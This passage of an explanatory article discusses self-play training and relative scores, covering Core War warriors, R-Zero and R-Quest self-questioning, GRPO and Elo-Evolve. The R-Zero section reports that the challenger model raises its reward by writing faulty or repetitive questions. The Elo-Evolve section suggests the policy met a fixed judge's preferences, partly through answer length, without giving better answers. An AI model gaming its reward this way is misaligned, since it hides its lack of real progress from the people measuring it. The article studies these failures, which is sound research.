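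Fan and Farina also trained a policy for no-limit hold'em and played it against the 2022 version of Slumbot for a million hands. The policy won 33 ± 19 mBB per hand, which they don't consider a decisive victory. Slumbot was a held-out opponent, so the match is some evidence of the policy's strength. But it is very weak evidence about exploitability, since the 2016 Slumbot finished second in its competition and still lost about 4,000 mBB per hand to a simple attack.

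## Language models: competing programs, self-set questions and group-relative rewards

While a poker policy chooses its own bets, a *language model* (a neural network that produces text) can compete less directly, by writing the programs that compete or the questions that another model has to answer. The score is still usually relative in both cases.

### Programs that compete for memory

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which players write short programs called warriors. A simulator places the warriors in one shared memory, typically with 8,000 cells, and runs one instruction from each in turn. Code and data occupy the same cells, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions and make it crash. The last warrior running wins.

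Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write warriors and then modify them. Each round searches for a new warrior that does well in battles with the earlier ones, which stay frozen. In round $t$ the objective is

$$w_t = \arg\max_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Fitness}(w;\{w_0,\dots,w_{t-1}\})\big],$$

where the average is over repeated battles.

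A battle between $N$ warriors has $N$ points in total, spread evenly over its duration, and the warriors still running at any moment share that moment's points equally. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. The average score is 1 in every battle where at least one warrior is still running at the end, so, like mean relative fitness, it can't show whether the warriors are getting better.

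Kumar and colleagues first tried a single round against a fixed opponent, with a separate run for each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the resulting programs could beat or tie with 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but the average program beat or tied with only 27.9%. Each program had probably overfitted to the one opponent it trained against.

The researchers then ran the method for many rounds, starting from 96 human warriors, and tested each round's champion against 317 human warriors it had not faced in training. On average, the share that the champions beat or tied with rose over the rounds. One warrior, which the researchers picked as an example of strong play, beat 80.1% and beat or tied with 84.5%. Some of this improvement may come from longer search, because each round starts with all the previous champions and modifies them further.

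Kumar and colleagues also varied how many predecessors a new warrior had to face. Runs with ten predecessors produced 77% fewer cycles of three warriors than runs with one. But average results against human-written warriors improved at every setting, including with one predecessor. Cycles and real progress can therefore occur in the same run, unlike in the disc game, which had only the cycle.

As the rounds went on, champions from separate runs also became increasingly alike in their scores across the full set of human test warriors, although their code remained as varied as before. In the disc game, by contrast, two policies that start at different points on the rim and turn 30 degrees per round would always stay the same distance apart. The convergence suggests that Core War rewards some general skill, which different programs can achieve in different ways. However, the tendency was weak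 and visible only when the researchers pooled many runs.

The changes within each run also shrank, but this is weaker evidence because, as with a hall of fame, later champions barely change the objective.

### Questions that are always half solved

A model that sets its own questions could in principle keep training without human-written exercises. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a language model, the challenger, writes maths questions, and another copy, the solver, answers each question ten times. There is no answer key, so the method treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

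Let $\hat p$ be the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The challenger's reward for the question is

$$1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty if other questions in the batch have similar wording. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers matched, and it gets 1 for each answer that agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise.

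The solver therefore starts every round with a score between 30% and 70%, whether the questions are easy sums or olympiad problems. The score can rise as the solver trains on those questions, but it falls back when the next set arrives, much as the win rate in the disc game fell back to 50% with each new opponent. The score also measures agreement rather than correctness, so a solver that gave the same wrong answer ten times would get full marks.

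To measure the two roles separately, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and had every solver answer all of them. They used answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the answer key. The results form a table like the ones for predators and prey, in which each entry is a percentage of correct answers.

| Questions from | Untrained model | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 2 | Solver after round 3 |
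|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Round 2 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 53.5 |
| Round 3 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 |

The first, second and third solvers scored 59.0%, 51.5% and 50.5% on the questions from their own rounds, but the third did slightly better than the first on every set. The first solver's score dropped from 59% on the first set to 47% on the third, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the questions became harder.

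With 200 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 12-point drop is probably real, while the third solver's lead over the first, at most 3.5 points, could easily be chance. Larger outside benchmarks are a better measure of the solver's progress.

The next table gives results for the same 4-billion-parameter model. The first column shows the average score on seven maths tests, and the others show scores on tests of broader knowledge and reasoning. The figures come from the paper and *R-Zero*'s project page.

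| Round | Maths | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | BBEH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.6 | 37.4 | 20.9 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 48.1 | 51.7 | 27.9 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 27.7 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 51.5 | 27.6 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | – | – |

Most of the gain came in the first round. Two of the three broader tests had already declined slightly by round 3, and the maths average fell by 2.6 points in round 4. A smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters did best after the first round and then got worse.

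Even a fixed benchmark can produce different scores depending on how researchers run it. The untrained model's MMLU-Pro score is 37.4 on the project page and 50.6 in the paper. The gain after three rounds is 14 points on the page and 5 in the paper. Within the paper, figures for the maths average after round 3 range from 49.1 to 49.9, a spread as large as the improvement from round 2 to round 3.

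*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a related method, Absolute Zero, which restricts self-play to coding tasks and checks them by running the code in Python instead of by majority vote. This makes each verdict of right or wrong much more reliable. The average training score still depends on which tasks the model sets, so it isn't an absolute measure of skill.

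In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 46.4 on the maths tests with Absolute Zero and 49.9 with R-Zero. On the broader tests, a different model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 16.0 with Absolute Zero and 11.1 with R-Zero. They report only one Absolute Zero result per model, so these figures don't show whether its performance also declines in later rounds.

### Ten rounds instead of three

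Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, reran R-Zero for ten rounds. On the same seven maths tests, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.2 before training to 49.1 in round 3, then fell to 34.6 in round 10, nearly 12 points below where it started. An evaluation of only the first three rounds would have shown steady improvement.

(The two teams agree on the score after round 3 but not on the score before training, which Huang and colleagues put at 42.6. The gain is therefore 6.5 points by one measurement and 2.9 by the other. More than half of the discrepancy comes from a single test, Minerva, where the untrained model's scores differ by 13.6 points.)

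Li and colleagues traced the decline to the questions. They had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check samples of 200 questions from each round for missing conditions, contradictions and other faults. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round 1 to 39.5% in round 5. In round 5, only 27.6% of the questions that passed R-Zero's agreement filter were valid.

So the filter made the problem worse, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove ill-posed questions. This is probably because a faulty question tends to produce conflicting answers, so it can look just like a hard question that the solver gets right half the time. The challenger can then raise its reward by writing faulty questions, without giving the solver anything useful to learn. Some of the later questions may therefore have been faulty rather than hard, which is another possible explanation for the first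 solver's drop from 59% to 47%.

To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, Li and colleagues trained two copies of the model on 1,273 questions each. Both sets included the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The copy trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9 on the maths tests, compared with 46.5 for the other copy.

Repetition was another problem. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but the challenger could generate differently worded questions that required the same calculation. By round 5, the five most common question types made up 69% of the training set, up from 17% in round 1.

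In round 10, the solver's most common answer was correct for only 2% of the valid questions. Yet the method kept picking questions on which a moderate share of the solver's answers agreed. The training score could therefore look normal even though nearly all the answers counted as correct were wrong.

Li and colleagues' method, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions. It then penalises the challenger for questions the solver rejects and withholds the reward for repeated questions, which a frozen copy of the original model identifies. R-Quest scored 51.9 in round 10 and was above R-Zero's best score in every round. Its score collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but fell less sharply without the repetition check and stayed above that of the untrained model.

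GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples that taught R-Quest's solver to recognise invalid questions, and the solver reviewed some of those examples in every round. This gave the training loop a fixed standard that R-Zero lacked, so R-Quest doesn't show that a model can improve indefinitely without outside help.

The rules of a game provide another kind of fixed standard, because they determine who has won. SPIRAL, which Li and colleagues cite among related systems, trains language models through self-play on zero-sum games and tests them on reasoning benchmarks. The average game reward in self-play is always zero, so any improvement in reasoning has to be measured on the benchmarks.

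### Advantages that always average zero

R-Zero and R-Quest both train their models with *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each question, the model produces a group of $G$ answers, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then calculates the answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

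The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. The next table applies the formula to a weak group of answers and a strong one.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

The average advantage is zero in every group because differences from a mean sum to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation also fixes the average squared advantage at 1. A chart of either average would therefore be flat however good or bad the answers were.

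This is no problem for training, which only needs to know which answers were better than usual for that question. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a share $p$ of the group is correct, then

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

A correct answer has an advantage of 3 when 10% of answers are correct and 0.33 when 90% are.

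If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them, as in the disengaged populations of the number game. This is one reason to train on questions of medium difficulty. Huang and colleagues choose questions that the model solves about half the time, based on a bound proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. The bound is largest at $p = \tfrac12$.

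As in biology, rescaling removes information. The average raw reward rose from 0.2 in the first group to 0.8 in the second, so a chart of raw rewards would show the improvement. But what the raw reward measures depends on its source. If a fixed checker marks answers to a fixed set of questions, the average is an absolute measure. If the questions change, as in R-Zero and Absolute Zero, a falling average could mean that the questions got harder. If the reward comes from comparison with a peer that is also learning, or from a judge that changes, the raw reward is itself relative.

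### A high rating from a frozen pool

*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with Elo ratings. The policy is a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, a judge compares the policy's answers with an opponent's, and each of the policy's answers receives a reward of 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

Zhao and colleagues call the method co-evolutionary, but only the policy learns. Its three opponents are existing models whose answers they generated before training and stored. The judge, Qwen3-14B, is a fixed model too. The part that changes is the mix of opponents, which depends on the ratings. If the policy has rating $R$ and opponent $k$ has rating $R_k$, the chance of choosing that opponent is proportional to

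$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{|R - R_k|}{T}\right).$$

A small $T$ makes the policy play almost entirely against the opponent closest to it in rating. The policy starts at a rating of 1350 and the opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000. With $T = 20$, the policy initially plays the 1400-rated opponent practically every time. With $T = 200$ it does so 79% of the time, and with $T = 2000$ only 38%.

The next table compares final ratings with win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with fixed reference answers.

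| $T$ | Policy's final Elo rating | AlpacaEval at step 700 | AlpacaEval at step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2400 | 50.8% | 43.6% |
| 200 | 2300 | 50.1% | 51.3% |
| 2000 | 2000 | 49.9% | 49.7% |

The run with the highest rating had the lowest benchmark score at step 900. By then it was training only against Qwen3-8B, the opponent whose rating started at 2000.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to Qwen3-8B becoming weaker, but the policy more plausibly overfitted to one opponent's answers or to the judge's preferences. Qwen3-8B can't have become weaker if its answers were stored in advance. Elsewhere, they support the idea of a weakening opponent with a benchmark score that fell from 8.15 to 7.86, but that score is for a policy trained against Qwen3-8B, not for Qwen3-8B itself.

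The ratings would be hard to interpret even without this problem. Zhao and colleagues set the opponents' starting ratings according to size and estimated ability, not match results. Suppose two opponents are equally strong, but one is rated 1,400 and the other 2,000. If those ratings stay fixed, a policy that wins 90% of its games against either would settle at about 1,780 against the first and 2,380 against the second. Its rating could then rise by 600 points just because it changed opponents.

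The judge's verdicts were also only loosely related to quality. Zhao and colleagues tested it on creative writing that experts had graded from 1 to 5. It picked the better answer in 55% of comparisons between answers one grade apart and 56% of those between answers four grades apart, though the second figure comes from only 53 pairs. Random guessing would give 50%. A fixed judge keeps the standard constant, but a policy can meet that standard without giving better answers.

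Answer length may explain much of the apparent progress. With the default settings, the policy's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 33.4% to 51.2% over 500 steps, but the length-corrected win rate rose only from 33.6% to 38.0%. On MT-Bench, another conversation test, the score rose from 7.84 to 8.04 by step 300 and fell back to 7.82 by step 500. The policy improved on a fixed standard, but by much less than its rating suggests.

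### When the evaluator changes too

Another drawback of a fixed judge is that a model may learn to satisfy it completely, leaving no higher score to reach. *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a July 2026 announcement from the University of Cambridge, gives this as the reason for letting agents and their evaluators improve together. But an evaluator could become more generous, which would raise scores without any improvement in the agents.

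*J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside a challenger and a solver. To keep the judge from learning from its own judgments, it uses pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them. For example, it ranks the solver's answer above the challenger's. The solver kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the comparison methods declined after two. The approach still assumes that the higher-ranked answer is usually better.

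In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), an agent is a language model together with the code that directs it. The search edits this code rather than the model. Some agents write papers, proofs or software, and others evaluate that work. The Cambridge team and its collaborators anchor these evaluators to human judgements and other outside data.

The method divides the search into epochs. In each epoch, a frozen evaluator grades all the agents in its field. New evaluators compete to replace it by grading a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. The one with the best score takes over at the end of the epoch, and the method then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

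If $Q(e)$ is an evaluator's true accuracy on the fixed examples, and the search estimates each evaluator's accuracy to within $\eta$, then a replacement satisfies

$$Q(e_{\text{new}}) \ge Q(e_{\text{old}}) - 2\eta.$$

If the error is up to 3 percentage points, for example, a new evaluator can be at most 6 points worse than the old one. All evaluators are tested on the same examples, unlike the networks in AlphaGo Zero's promotion test, so they can't appear to keep improving while cycling.

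For papers and software, this standard is not entirely fixed, because the method also rewards new evaluators for rejecting work that their predecessors accepted, and that set of work changes over time. The resulting paper reviewer was less accurate on the human decisions than a more lenient reviewer from a search with a frozen evaluator, but it accepted papers by people and by AI at similar rates, whereas the lenient reviewer favoured those by AI.

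When a new evaluator takes over, an agent's score often drops and then climbs again. Iacob and colleagues therefore use a fixed panel, rather than training scores, to compare paper writers or provers across epochs. They choose the best agent from each epoch, and the panel grades its work after the search.

For papers, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of those by a writer from the new method, compared with 21.8% for a writer from a search with frozen evaluators at a similar cost. One of the reviewers also came from the new method, but the advantage remains without it, with averages of 42.0% and 25.7%. The reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 81% of the new writer's papers and another only 2%. No human reviewers saw the papers, so the results don't show that people would find them better.

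The evidence that the new method improves proofs is weaker. The best new prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, while an existing hand-designed prover averaged 4.07, with standard errors of about 0.4. Without the new method's own grader on the panel, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08.

The software benchmark runs each program against fixed tests, so its results don't depend on an AI judge. On tasks that Iacob and colleagues kept out of the search, the new method's coding agent passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for the agent from the frozen-evaluator search. Both agents used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. With a simple standard setup, the same model at that setting passed 68.8%. During the search, the changing code reviewer supplemented the fixed tests.
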